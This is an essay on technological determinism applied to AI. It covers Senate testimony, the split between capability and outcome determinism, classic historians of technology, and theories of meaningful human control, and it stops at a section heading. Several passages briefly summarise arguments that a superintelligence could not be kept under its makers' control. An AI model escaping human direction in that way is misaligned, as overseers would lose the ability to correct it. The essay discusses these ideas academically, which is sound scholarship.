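# Does the existence of a technology mean losing control of it? Capability, outcome and technological determinism, applied to AI

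## The step from "it exists" to "nobody controls it"

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. The hard version holds that technology drives social change and leaves people no effective choice. The soft version holds that technology is a strong but partial cause, acting together with institutions, interests and choices. Scholars who study technology have mostly given up the hard version, but the historian G. Pascal Zachary complains in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) that it is still popular outside universities. He quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who likewise complained some 25 years earlier that most people think of technical change as something to keep up with, and hardly as something to deliberate about.

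In public argument, people usually reason that because a technology is possible, already exists, or runs inside systems everybody depends on, human beings can no longer direct it. They have drawn this inference about many technologies, and now draw it mostly about artificial intelligence.

### The inference in the US Senate

In March 2023 executives and researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. Two months later a US Senate subcommittee held its first hearing on AI oversight, and CBS News, in *Father of ChatGPT*, quoted Senator Cory Booker as saying of the idea of a pause, "There's no way to stop this moving forward." That September Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the same subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle".

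Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the whole series, six hearings in 2023 and 2024 with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then went through the testimony statement by statement, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them by the general picture of AI they expressed. The three recurring pictures were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that AI is inevitable, and that American companies are building American values into it.

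In her discussion of inevitability, Leach traces how an observation about the present became a conclusion about policy. Industry witnesses began with facts about existing software, such as that the algorithms are published and that a program can easily be sent anywhere in the world. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke as though release were certain and the only choice was between introducing AI gradually, so that society could adjust, and building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Senators spoke in similar terms. Booker had already said at the first hearing, four months before Dally testified, that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that assuming inevitability made limits on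 AI look unworkable before anyone had weighed them. She adds that it made the legislators' work easier, because they would not have to solve the problems of a technology that could not be stopped.

Her study shows that some participants reasoned this way, but it gives little indication of how many, because she provides representative quotations and no counts. The number of participants is also unclear. In her main text, ten of the sixteen participants come from the technology industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them labelled purely as industry.

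The transcripts also fit her reading less well than the quotations do, because the speakers' proposals suggest they thought law could affect AI. Blumenthal made a prediction about the pause but did not call it impossible. He did call AI's development "inexorable" in his opening statement that day, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), but he then proposed licences for companies doing high-risk development, outside audits, and legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* records that at the first hearing Altman asked for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable systems, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted safety reviews before wide release and a power to recall products.

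Booker ruled out a pause because no body existed to enforce one. The legislature he sat in could have created such a body, although an American agency could not by itself have bound developers abroad. Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, used the genie metaphor to support a conclusion that Leach leaves out. Dally argued that because the technology had already spread, safe AI would need common rules with every major power taking part. He also assured the senators that "we humans will always decide" how much decision-making power to hand over to AI models.

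So most of these speakers claimed less than Leach attributes to them. They believed that AI development would continue and that nobody could recall what had already been released, but not that it was too late to regulate how AI was used. Zachary seems to apply the same reading to Senator Bernie Sanders, whose October 2025 video lecture he takes as describing AI as an alien force acting on Americans from outside. In the passage Zachary quotes, Sanders treats a transformation as certain but who gains from it as undecided, and he goes on to propose a 32-hour working week without loss of pay. Still, Leach is right about slowing development down, which the senators she quotes dismissed in a sentence or two with hardly any argument.

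### Five links and their premises

The full inference has six stages: a technology is feasible, somebody builds it, it becomes available to many people, they use it, other activities come to rely on it, and nobody can direct it. Each step from one stage to the next depends on a premise that speakers rarely state.

The step from feasible to built rests on the premise that somebody with the means wants the technology enough to pay for it, and that nobody who could stop them will. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepted something like this in April 2025, when he called the progress of AI inexorable in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. But in the same essay he argued that whether AI can be slowed down depends on who is ahead. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected rivalry to make any slowdown essentially impossible. If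 democracies had a lead of a year or two, he thought they could use part of that lead for safety research.

A technology that has been built becomes available to everyone only if it is easy to copy and impossible to recall. That is often true of software, but it depends on how the maker releases it. At the July 2023 hearing, Amodei explained that a company running a model on its own machines can monitor what people do with it, alter it, or revoke a user's access. After an uncontrolled release of the model itself, the company can do none of this. For hardware, Dally maintained that no nation or company holds a chokepoint over AI development, whereas Amodei supports export controls on chips because he thinks they could hold China back by a year or two. Dally's employer, NVIDIA, sells such chips, so he had an interest in the answer. Even if both men are right about the published algorithms,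 they would still disagree about the machines that train the largest models.

The step from available to used assumes that enough people will want to use the technology, and that law, cost and custom will not stop them. How many people are enough depends on the use. Blumenthal mentioned a group that had modified the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce sexual images of people without their consent, which took only a handful of willing people. Adoption across a profession takes many more people, and institutions can refuse it. Dally gave the example of a medical chatbot, which in the United States has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration like any other medical tool.

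For a technology in use to become integrated, people must also rearrange their work and equipment around it until it is hard to do without. Leach quotes a 1980 essay in which Winner observed that people have the most latitude for choice when a technology is first introduced, and less as investment, equipment and habit settle around the early decisions. This explains why choice tends to narrow, but it doesn't apply to everything people use, since many products come and go without anything else coming to depend on them.

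**From integrated to beyond direction.** The last premise, that a technology too hard to remove is also too hard to change, is the weakest of the five. No modern economy could do without aviation or banking, yet governments direct both in great detail. Dally listed flying and banking among the activities that need a licence because they can do serious harm. Dependence on a technology rules out removing it, but can still leave society able to decide who may operate it, for what purposes, and who is liable.

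Someone who is nearly sure of each of the five links in the chain should be considerably less sure of the conclusion, because all five must hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a 90 per cent chance of holding once the one before it has held. The probability that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With 80 per cent at each link, it falls to about 33 per cent.

A shorter argument is that if a machine can select and carry out actions by itself, building it might be enough to put it beyond anyone's control, even if it isn't widely available and people haven't long depended on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at practically every mental task. Their argument has fewer steps but needs a stronger premise, that the makers of such a system could not keep it to what they intended. Dally rejected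 that premise in 2023, arguing that an AI system can affect only what people have connected its outputs to.

### Two claims that come apart

The first two links support *capability determinism*, the claim that whatever is technically feasible and important will come to exist and then stay available. The start-up Mechanize has defended a claim of this kind about the automation of work. The last three links support *outcome determinism*, the claim that once a capability exists, no choice anyone could make would change its uses or effects.

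"Capability determinism" and "outcome determinism" are working labels, while the established terms are hard and soft technological determinism. The two distinctions only partly overlap. A hard determinist must accept outcome determinism and usually accepts capability determinism too. A soft determinist can accept that important inventions always arrive and still think that institutions and choices help determine their effects.

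Fire shows that neither claim implies the other. Most kitchens have matches, and no government could make people forget how to light one. But what people burn with them depends on habits, building codes and laws against arson, so the capability is permanent while the outcome is open. A campfire in a dry forest on a windy day is the opposite case. Nobody has to light it, but once it has spread to the trees, the wind determines where it goes and the campers can't control it.

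Since the claims are independent, a person can hold both, either one, or neither. All four positions have had defenders.

| | Accepts outcome determinism | Rejects outcome determinism |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts capability determinism** | Jacques Ellul: technical development follows its own course and carries society with it | Amodei: nobody can stop AI's progress, but people can steer it |
| **Rejects capability determinism** | Yudkowsky and Soares: nobody has to build superintelligence, but nobody could direct it afterwards | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: people can shape both the development of AI and its effects |

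Amodei's place is the easiest to confirm because he stated his position in one sentence: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." By steering he meant choosing the order in which developers build things, the applications they pursue and the details of how they introduce them. He did not think steering was assured. Most of the essay argues for interpretability, the attempt to understand the inner workings of AI models, and he called it basically unacceptable to deploy very powerful systems without understanding how they work. Dally belongs in the same cell, though he is far less worried.

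The classification of the French sociologist Ellul follows the usual reading of *The Technological Society* (1954), in which he described modern technique as autonomous. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the outcome conditional on someone building superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both of them work, campaigns for an international "off switch" for AI development, which makes sense only if building it is optional. Their outcome determinism applies only to superintelligence, not to technology in general.

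The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They belong a little less clearly in the lower row than in the right-hand column, because they also doubt that governments could keep capable models from spreading. Capability determinism claims both that a technology will come to exist and that it will stay available. The second claim is easier to believe, and a person may well accept one without the other.

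### What opposed camps have in common

The table separates people who would all resist being called determinists, but a study of AI manifestos suggests that the label often fits. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one programmatic text from each of three mutually hostile camps. MIRI's *The Problem* represents those who fear human extinction, and the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The third text is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members concentrate on the harm AI does now to marginalised people. The paper compares the future hoped for or feared in each text, the social order it favours, the role it gives to science, and how much room it leaves for human agency.

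On agency, they found all three texts deterministic. MIRI predicts that superintelligence will almost certainly lead to human disempowerment or extinction unless governments intervene drastically. Andreessen says he is not a technological determinist, but he expects technology and free markets to lead to prosperity and every alternative to fail. DAIR says that people can reshape or refuse AI, but expects it to keep reproducing existing inequality for as long as present institutions and funders control the research. The texts forecast catastrophe, abundance and injustice respectively, but each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the programme it proposes.

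That "unless" matters a good deal, and Oldenburg and Papyshev pass over it rather quickly when they call MIRI's narrative fatalistic. A fatalist thinks that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does, but all three texts call for action, presumably in the belief that it would work. None of the three is a clear case of capability determinism either. MIRI wants to halt development, DAIR defends the choice not to build, and Andreessen attacks regulation because he thinks it can hold technology back. The camps do share a conditional form of outcome determinism, the view that this technology under these arrangements will have certain effects, which ordinary adjustments along the way will not change much. The study uses only one text for each camp, so it cannot show how widely their members hold this view.

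Commercial rivals also converge, but on the other claim. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is a confident prophecy of about a thousand words, while Amodei's is about ten thousand words long and full of qualifications. Barkett finds that both present the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do) as the next stage of history, and that neither mentions a future in which other institutions set the pace. He accepts that talk of inevitability may also help support a company's valuation and manage its regulators. That is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it does not make the claim false. Barkett looked only at the two texts, so he has no evidence on whether they convinced readers.

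Oldenburg and Papyshev also look for determinism in government policy, but there they use the word too broadly for it to be of much use. One example is the 2023 US executive order that imposed duties on developers whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. They object that the rule assumes more computing power leads directly to more capability, and more capability to more danger. That assumption, which may well be wrong, is about how to predict a technology's effects, and the officials who relied on it were trying to direct the technology.

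## Hard and soft technological determinism

Historians of technology usually take the terms "hard" and "soft" from *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection of essays edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx. Smith and Marx place the two versions at opposite ends of a spectrum. Hard determinism attributes the power to cause change to technology itself, while soft determinism attributes it to people acting for economic, political and cultural reasons.

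The book also distinguishes whether determinism is true from how widely it is believed. Two of its essays use popular American prints, in which railways, steamships and telegraph lines carry civilisation across the continent, to show how firmly nineteenth-century Americans believed that machines produced progress. Another contributor, Rosalind Williams, concluded that people, not machines, create technological determinism. According to *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the book on the blog The Frailest Thing, she meant that people acted on the belief whether or not it was true.

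### James's soft determinism and the historians'

The psychologist and philosopher William James had used the same two adjectives about free will in an 1884 lecture, "The Dilemma of Determinism". Determinists in his sense hold that the past fixes every later event, including every human choice. Hard determinists conclude that nobody is free. Soft determinists accept the same premise but, according to Simply Psychology's *Soft Determinism In Psychology*, maintain that people can still have free will and be responsible for what they do. James called soft determinism "a quagmire of evasion" and thought the past left some events open.

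So James's soft determinist is as much a determinist as the hard one. A soft *technological* determinist claims only that technology is a partial cause. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) conflated the two in *Do Machines Make History?*, which the 1994 book reprints. He urged his readers to practise what James "called a 'soft determinism'" about the influence of machines, by which Heilbroner meant that their influence is partial. James had used the term to criticise a different view.

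Confusing technological determinism with determinism about free will encourages bad arguments. Free choices can add up to a very predictable result, so human free will doesn't prevent technology from determining society, though people sometimes say it does. For example, every shopkeeper in a town may be free to refuse card payments, yet nearly all of them may accept cards because their customers would otherwise go elsewhere. It is just as mistaken to argue that technology's effects must be inevitable because every event has a cause. Even if the past fixes everything, the most important causes might be harvests, religions or elections, so someone who believes that everything is determined can consistently think that technology has made little difference.

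Reading James's meaning into the historians' term would also wrongly suggest that soft technological determinists concede outcome determinism and merely add that we are free in some sense. *Free will, determinism and the "problem" of structure and agency* opens with a passage in which the sociologist Émile Durkheim says that sociology need not choose between free will and determinism, and only has to apply the principle of causality to social life. The dispute about technology likewise leaves that choice open, because it is about how much each cause contributes.

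### A fixed order of inventions

Heilbroner began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. He split it into two questions: why technologies appear in the order they do, and how a given technology shapes social relations.

He believed that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue", so a society must have the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. He offered three pieces of evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that they are working at a common frontier. Second, technology seems to advance in small steps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, he thought many scientists would be willing to predict, in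 general terms, what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

Heilbroner admitted that none of this was proof, and added two deeper reasons: engineers are limited by existing knowledge, and they need industries able to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. A useful one required large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Many trades also have to adjust to a new machine, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital. Heilbroner thought Charles Babbage's calculating machine came too soon for the industries of its day.

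These constraints explain very well why inventions do not come early, but they explain much less well why inventions come at all. A steam engine needs accurate casting, but this does not show that a society with accurate casting will build steam engines. Heilbroner's claim therefore falls short of capability determinism. He also limited it to societies interested in developing a technology of production, and conceded that we know extremely little about why some societies have that interest and others do not.

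Heilbroner's evidence also has problems. Ogburn and Thomas, two American sociologists of the 1920s, had already used simultaneous invention to argue that inventions are inevitable, asking whether the steamboat was not bound to appear once there were boats and steam engines. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, reply that supposedly identical inventions often turn out to differ in important ways. In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes S. C. Gilfillan, another sociologist of invention, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that invention is not random. That seems right, but 21 ways of flying suggest that a great many people wanted to fly, rather than that invention follows a single path.

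Heilbroner acknowledged that demand affects where technology advances. Manufacturers in France, and later independently in England, introduced the system of interchangeable parts, which lets a factory assemble a product from standard pieces. The system didn't catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

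### What the steam-mill brings with it

Heilbroner was more careful about social effects. He argued that a technology requires a particular kind of workforce. Craftsmen with some skill could work a hand-mill at home or in a small workshop, at widely varying hours. The steam-mill required less-skilled workers who came to a factory and worked while the machinery was running. It also required managers to supervise a large workforce, in place of a master who worked beside his men.

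But Heilbroner did not think the machinery determined who owned the factory. The Soviet Union used much the same equipment as capitalist countries and called itself socialist, so he suggested that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager, rather than the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner predicted that the computer would bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but he could not say whether they would serve a capitalist or a commissar.

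Even inside the workplace, he warned against overstating the influence of machines. Against engineers' claim that the typewriter had brought women into offices, he cited Gilfillan's point that Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters. Engineers also design machines to suit the education and wages of the people who will run them, so machines partly reflect the social relations they help to form.

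His last limit was historical. Under a market system with little political control, firms adopt whatever is profitable and nobody decides on the overall result, so technology looks like an impersonal force acting on society from outside. Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism was a problem of one period, when technical change had sped up but the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. Brian Martin, reviewing the 1994 book, describes him as confining the theory to capitalism, which isn't quite right, because the essay extends it to any socialism that puts maximum production or minimum cost first. In a new chapter for that book, Heilbroner retreated further, towards the view that technology and society influence each other. Even in 1967, though, he held the view, unusual for a determinist, that enough public control could end the problem.

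### Bimber's argument about the name

A theory with so many exceptions may not count as determinism. In the same book, the political scientist Bruce Bimber found that writers used "technological determinism" for three different ideas.

The *normative* reading is that a society judges everything by efficiency and productivity, which it has let become independent of its political and ethical values. The *unintended-consequences* reading is that technologies have effects nobody foresaw. The *nomological* reading, from the Greek word for law, is that technology causes social change in a law-like way. Inventions follow from one another by a logic that society does not set, and society has to adapt.

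Bimber tested whether each reading was both technological and deterministic. The normative reading fails because its cause is an attitude, and people can change their attitudes. The unintended-consequences reading also fails, because laws and wars have unforeseen effects too, and an unforeseen effect may still have been avoidable. That leaves the nomological reading, which Bimber thought was technological only if "technology" means physical artefacts. If the word also covers the way people organise production, then the claim that technology shapes society partly means that society shapes itself.

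After defining the view this strictly, Bimber examined the debate over whether Karl Marx held it. He concluded that any theory of history that met the definition would be implausible, and he recommended dropping the language of determinism from the subject.

A law of this kind is implausible because one exception refutes it. The historian Lynn White attributed feudalism to the stirrup. He argued that stirrups let a rider strike hard without falling off, but that fighting this way required expensive horses, armour and training, so a society that adopted it had to give land to an elite of mounted warriors. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Where feudalism did appear, other conditions helped, such as a decline in trade that had left land as the only reliable source of wealth.

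Bimber's definition is clear, but, as Martin remarks, hardly any historian of technology fits it. The Frailest Thing treats Heilbroner as its representative, but he hardly fits it either, because he thinks the steam-mill is compatible with both capitalism and Soviet socialism. The senators who dismissed a pause in AI development do not fit it either, because they were not appealing to a law of history, so refuting such a law does not show that they were wrong about the pause.

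### Can technique choose for itself?

Ellul comes closest to holding the full doctrine, although Bimber's definition would exclude him too. Ellul used "technique" to mean any method people adopt for its efficiency, including management, administration and propaganda as well as machines. His theory is therefore nearest to the normative reading. But he concluded that technique has become autonomous and effectively makes its own choices, which is the strongest conclusion drawn by anyone discussed here.

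In Ellul's account, people still act, but those who compare methods by their efficiency have nothing left to decide once they have measured it. They don't choose which method is more efficient, just as nobody chooses that four is greater than three. A person can insist on a less efficient method but will fall behind those who don't. Ellul added that techniques multiply by themselves, because each one creates problems that only another technique can solve. Cars, for instance, cause congestion, which requires traffic engineering. Someone who wants to give up one technique soon finds that others depend on it.

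The main objection is that efficiency is a ratio of outputs to inputs, and someone has to decide which ones count. The farm that produces the most grain per worker is often not the one that produces the most per hectare, and a third may use the least water. Ellul's comparison with three and four works only after someone has chosen the scale, which a technology cannot do because it has no purposes of its own.

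A defender of Ellul could answer that competition determines the scale. A firm whose costs are too high will fail whatever its owner values, and an army that refuses better weapons may lose the war.

This is his best reply, but it changes the theory. Rivalry between people under particular rules then drives the choice, and different rules can favour a different method. Interchangeable parts failed in France and England because too few buyers or officials wanted them. A later section discusses this rivalry through the work of the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

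Other critics think Ellul mistook a local condition for a universal one. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Subversive Rationalization* that determinists confuse technology in general with the technologies the West has developed in the last century, whose social origins are hidden. Leo Marx blamed the word "technology" itself. He argued that older terms such as "machinery" and "the mechanical arts" had become inadequate by the mid-nineteenth century, and that their replacement was hazardous because it was so general, according to *Leo Marx and Jacques Ellul on Technological Determinism* (2011), a post on the blog The Frailest Thing. It is easier to attribute a will to "technology" than to a particular railway company. The post accepts this, but answers that the large systems people felt powerless against existed before anyone had a name for them.

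Describing technology as autonomous can also let people avoid responsibility for it. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, quoted in Aberystwyth University's notes on the subject, complained that even the most senior managers presented themselves as "innocent victims of a technology for which they accept no responsibility".

### Where each author stands

*Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (van de Poel, 2020) separates two assumptions that writers like Ellul combine. The first is that technology develops by its own laws and is hardly open to human choice. The second is that its impact on society is deterministic. MacKenzie and Wajcman make almost the same division, between determinism as a theory of technology and determinism as a theory of society.

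The assumption about impact is close to outcome determinism, but the assumption about development is only loosely related to capability determinism, because it concerns why technologies arrive. A technology might be certain to arrive because so many people want it, without following any laws of its own.

| | Does technology develop by its own laws? | Does it fix its social effects? |
|---|---|---|
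| Ellul | Yes | Yes |
| Heilbroner | Largely: the order is fixed, but society influences the areas of advance | Partly: it fixes skills and supervision, but not the political system |
| Bimber | Not by any plausible law of history | Not by any plausible law of history |
| Smith and Marx's soft determinist | No: people develop it for many reasons | Partly |
| MacKenzie and Wajcman | No: existing technology is a precondition, but not the only force | Partly |
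| van de Poel | No, but some developments are very hard to steer | No: each shapes the other |

The table leaves out James because his question was not about technology. Van de Poel places only Ellul among these writers; the other placements are based on what each writer argued.

Heilbroner, MacKenzie and Wajcman are all soft determinists about society, but they disagree about where determinism is most mistaken. Heilbroner was most confident in it as an account of the sequence of inventions. MacKenzie and Wajcman think it is partly true of society but much more seriously mistaken about technology. They also think this mistake does the political damage, because people who believe that technology changes on its own ask how to adapt to it and never how to shape it. The evidence above better supports MacKenzie and Wajcman, since Heilbroner's constraints rule out inventions arriving early but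 don't select a single path.

Labelling an author's entire work as determinist or not remains unreliable, because scholars classify the same authors differently. Swer notes that Merritt Roe Smith named Lewis Mumford, Ellul and Langdon Winner as the three key determinist thinkers. Van de Poel, however, uses Winner as a leading example of the opposite view and says Mumford's early work also belongs to it.

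### Three perspectives on AI

Van de Poel then describes three perspectives and applies each to AI. People who see technology as an *autonomous force* include both optimists and pessimists. The optimists call AI inescapable and want to invest heavily in it before competitors do. Van de Poel points out that this can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a government that expects its rivals to race will start racing and so give them a reason to do the same. Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen similarly remark, in a quotation the magazine Technology and Society printed above Zachary's article, that influential people's belief in technology as the driver of history has real consequences.

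His pessimists are the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned in 2014 that AI could end mankind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. Van de Poel values their warnings but thinks they offer little help with improving AI. Neither man is a good example of determinism, however, because Hawking was describing a possibility, and much of Bostrom's book is about how AI's makers might keep control of it.

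Those who see technology as a *human product* believe that designers can build chosen values into it. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI named four principles for doing this: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Van de Poel finds this approach more useful than prophecy, but he sees two problems that it overlooks. AI offers advantages in trade and war, so some governments may ignore the principles. And a system that learns from its surroundings may behave in ways its designers did not expect. This machine autonomy is a property of a particular system and differs from Ellul's idea that technical development as a whole runs itself.

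Van de Poel prefers a *co-evolutionary* perspective, in which technology and society change each other, some developments become very hard to alter, and new technologies have effects that nobody could have anticipated. He recommends introducing AI gradually, with small guided trials before wide use, as medicine does with drugs and vaccines. He admits this may sound idealistic. The comparison with medicine is also weak in one respect, because doctors can stop giving a drug but a developer cannot recall a published model.

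### What would refute soft determinism?

Martin observes that mutual influence seems to be the standard position among the historians. It is also very hard to disagree with, because it fits opposite results and doesn't predict which will occur. If two countries adopt the same technology and come to resemble each other, a soft determinist can credit the technology, and if they remain different, the soft determinist can credit their institutions.

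*Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, by Paragas and Lin, proposes placing technological and social determinism on a continuum. This describes the literature fairly, but it doesn't help much either, because someone who claims a place in the middle still has not said what we should expect to see.

Heilbroner's claim about managers shows how to make a claim about technology specific enough to test. Suppose one democracy and one dictatorship use hand-mills, and another democracy and another dictatorship use steam-mills. If workers keep strict factory hours only in the two steam-mill countries, the machinery is a good explanation of the hours. If workers may strike only in the two democracies, the machinery doesn't explain the right to strike. "Technology influences working life" is true in this example, but we learn almost nothing from it. "Steam power brings strict hours under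 either kind of government" is more informative because it could have turned out false.

The example also shows why it makes little sense to ask how much technology matters in general. Technology explains none of the differences between the two steam-mill countries, because they have the same technology, but it explains all of the difference in hours between the two democracies. When an effect needs two causes together, it may not be possible to assign a meaningful percentage to either. If feudalism needed both the stirrup and a shortage of wealth other than land, removing either would have prevented it.

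A soft determinist has to name the technology, the outcome, and the situation to compare it with, and say which other conditions the effect depends on. UMSL's *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes, contains two versions definite enough to argue about. The first is that technology fixes the range of options and society selects among them. A society that did something outside the supposed range would refute it. The second is that technology is the most important source of change. Defending it requires listing the rival causes and comparing them.

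The historian Thomas Misa argued in the 1994 book that determinism looks plausible in accounts of whole societies but not in accounts of particular firms, so a claim about one cannot rest on evidence about the other. Thomas Hughes thought that social explanations suit young technical systems and determinist ones suit mature systems, so a claim should also specify the system's age.

"AI will influence employment" meets none of these requirements. A usable prediction would be that the number of claims clerks will fall by at least half within ten years of insurers adopting software that can settle routine claims, whether or not the law makes dismissal expensive. If clerks kept their jobs in countries with strict dismissal laws and lost them elsewhere, that prediction would be false. The result would still be consistent with a weaker prediction, that the software cuts these jobs where employers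 are free to dismiss people.

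## What it means for people to control a technology

The claim that people have lost control of a technology is as vague as "technology influences society" unless the speaker specifies who has lost control, what they can no longer control, and what kind of control they used to have.

Human control of a technology is the ability of a specified person or group to bring about, change or stop a specified aspect of it, such as its creation, spread, design, use or effects. For example, a driver can stop her car but can't redesign its engine. The manufacturer can redesign the engine but can't decide where customers drive. A city can close a street to cars, and a government can set emissions limits for every car sold in the country, but neither can stop people elsewhere from building cars. So the claim that nobody controls the car is false if it is about traffic on a particular street, but close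 to true if it is about whether cars exist at all.

Stopping a technology and steering it are different abilities, as the regulation of aviation shows. People also use "control" to mean that somebody must answer for what happens, even if that person has no present ability to change it. A driver whose brakes fail on a hill can't stop the car, but if she ignored a mechanic's warning about them the week before, she has to answer for the crash.

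### Unable or only unlikely

People often say that nobody can stop something when they mean that nobody will. Senator Blumenthal predicted that AI developers would not pause, which left open whether they could. Someone who has eaten breakfast every day for forty years could skip it tomorrow, even though she almost certainly won't.

As a rough test, a person has the ability to do something if she would succeed if she tried, however unlikely she is to try. The test needs care with governments, because passing a law is easier than keeping it in force. A government that banned private cars might lose the next election to a party that promised to bring them back. It would have had the ability to ban cars for a year or two, but perhaps not for twenty years.

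Groups raise a further difficulty. An engineer who objects to a weapon can refuse to work on it, but her employer can hire someone else, so she controls her own part in the project and not whether the weapon exists. If every qualified engineer refused, nobody could build it. It doesn't follow that the engineers as a group can prevent it. They can do so only if they have some way of reaching a common decision and making their members keep to it, such as a union or a licensing body. Without one, each engineer may wish that nobody would build the weapon and still take the job, because she expects that somebody else otherwise will. (A later section works through a model of adoption with a similar structure.)

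In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) describe a very small group that has a procedure for making decisions together, a university department that votes to install automatic corridor lights. Its members still control the lighting if they can reverse the decision at another meeting, even without a wall switch. If the university's administrators made the decision and the department has no say in it, the members don't control the lighting, even if it suits them well.

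By this standard, humanity as a whole may not control anything. Everyone could give up any technology tomorrow if they all chose to, but they have no shared process for making that decision.

### Guidance control

In their influential account, *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish *guidance control*, the control a person needs to be responsible for an action, from the power to make things turn out differently. In one of their examples, a learner called Sally steers a driving-school car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car to the right himself if she had tried to go any other way. Sally could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she steered it and is responsible for the turn.

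Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process behind the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that in a fairly wide range of circumstances it would let the person recognise strong reasons for acting differently and could lead her to act on them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) illustrate a failure of this condition with an agoraphobic man who sees that someone in the street needs help and knows he ought to go out, but stays inside because of his fear. Second, the process must be the person's own, which requires her to understand that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly blame her for them. Brainwashing fails this condition, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because she chose the method knowing that it was random.

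Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to machines by treating them as part of the process through which people act. They wanted to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners had introduced into the debate on autonomous weapons without saying much about what it required. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions into requirements called tracking and tracing.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. For example, a program may correctly label every test photograph of wolves and huskies by relying on the snow behind most of the wolves. It does not track the difference between the animals, because it will label a husky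 in the snow as a wolf.

A driverless car that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists fails the tracking condition on an ordinary street, because the people responsible for it want it to avoid hitting anyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the same car could meet the condition if it ran in lanes closed to everyone else. The road's designers would have removed the situations the car can't handle safely, without changing the car.

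A system can track people's reasons while serving a bad purpose. A commander may use a weapon she knows can't comply with the laws of war for an unlawful attack, because it will do what she wants. Nyholm describes value alignment, the attempt to give AI systems values that agree with ours, as another supposed means of control. It differs a little from tracking, because a machine that held firmly to people's present values might not respond when they changed their minds, and it would then fail to track their reasons.

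**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and realises that others may hold her responsible for it. The commander who plans the unlawful attack meets this condition too. Suppose instead that the programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition then fails, because no one person has both the necessary knowledge and the necessary sense of responsibility.

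The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) thinks tracking is too strict a requirement for control. He imagines a thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat can't respond to the colleague's needs because it has no information about them. Wood says the owner still controls the thermostat and has simply been forgetful.

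This seems right about the thermostat, but it may not refute the theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the human operators in the system that must do the tracking, so it could be enough that the owner would have changed the setting if he had thought of his colleague. The driverless car in their example, which has its own lane, doesn't weigh moral reasons either. The disagreement is over how much people can do in advance, by choosing settings and surroundings, to make up for what a machine cannot detect later.

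### The responsibility gap

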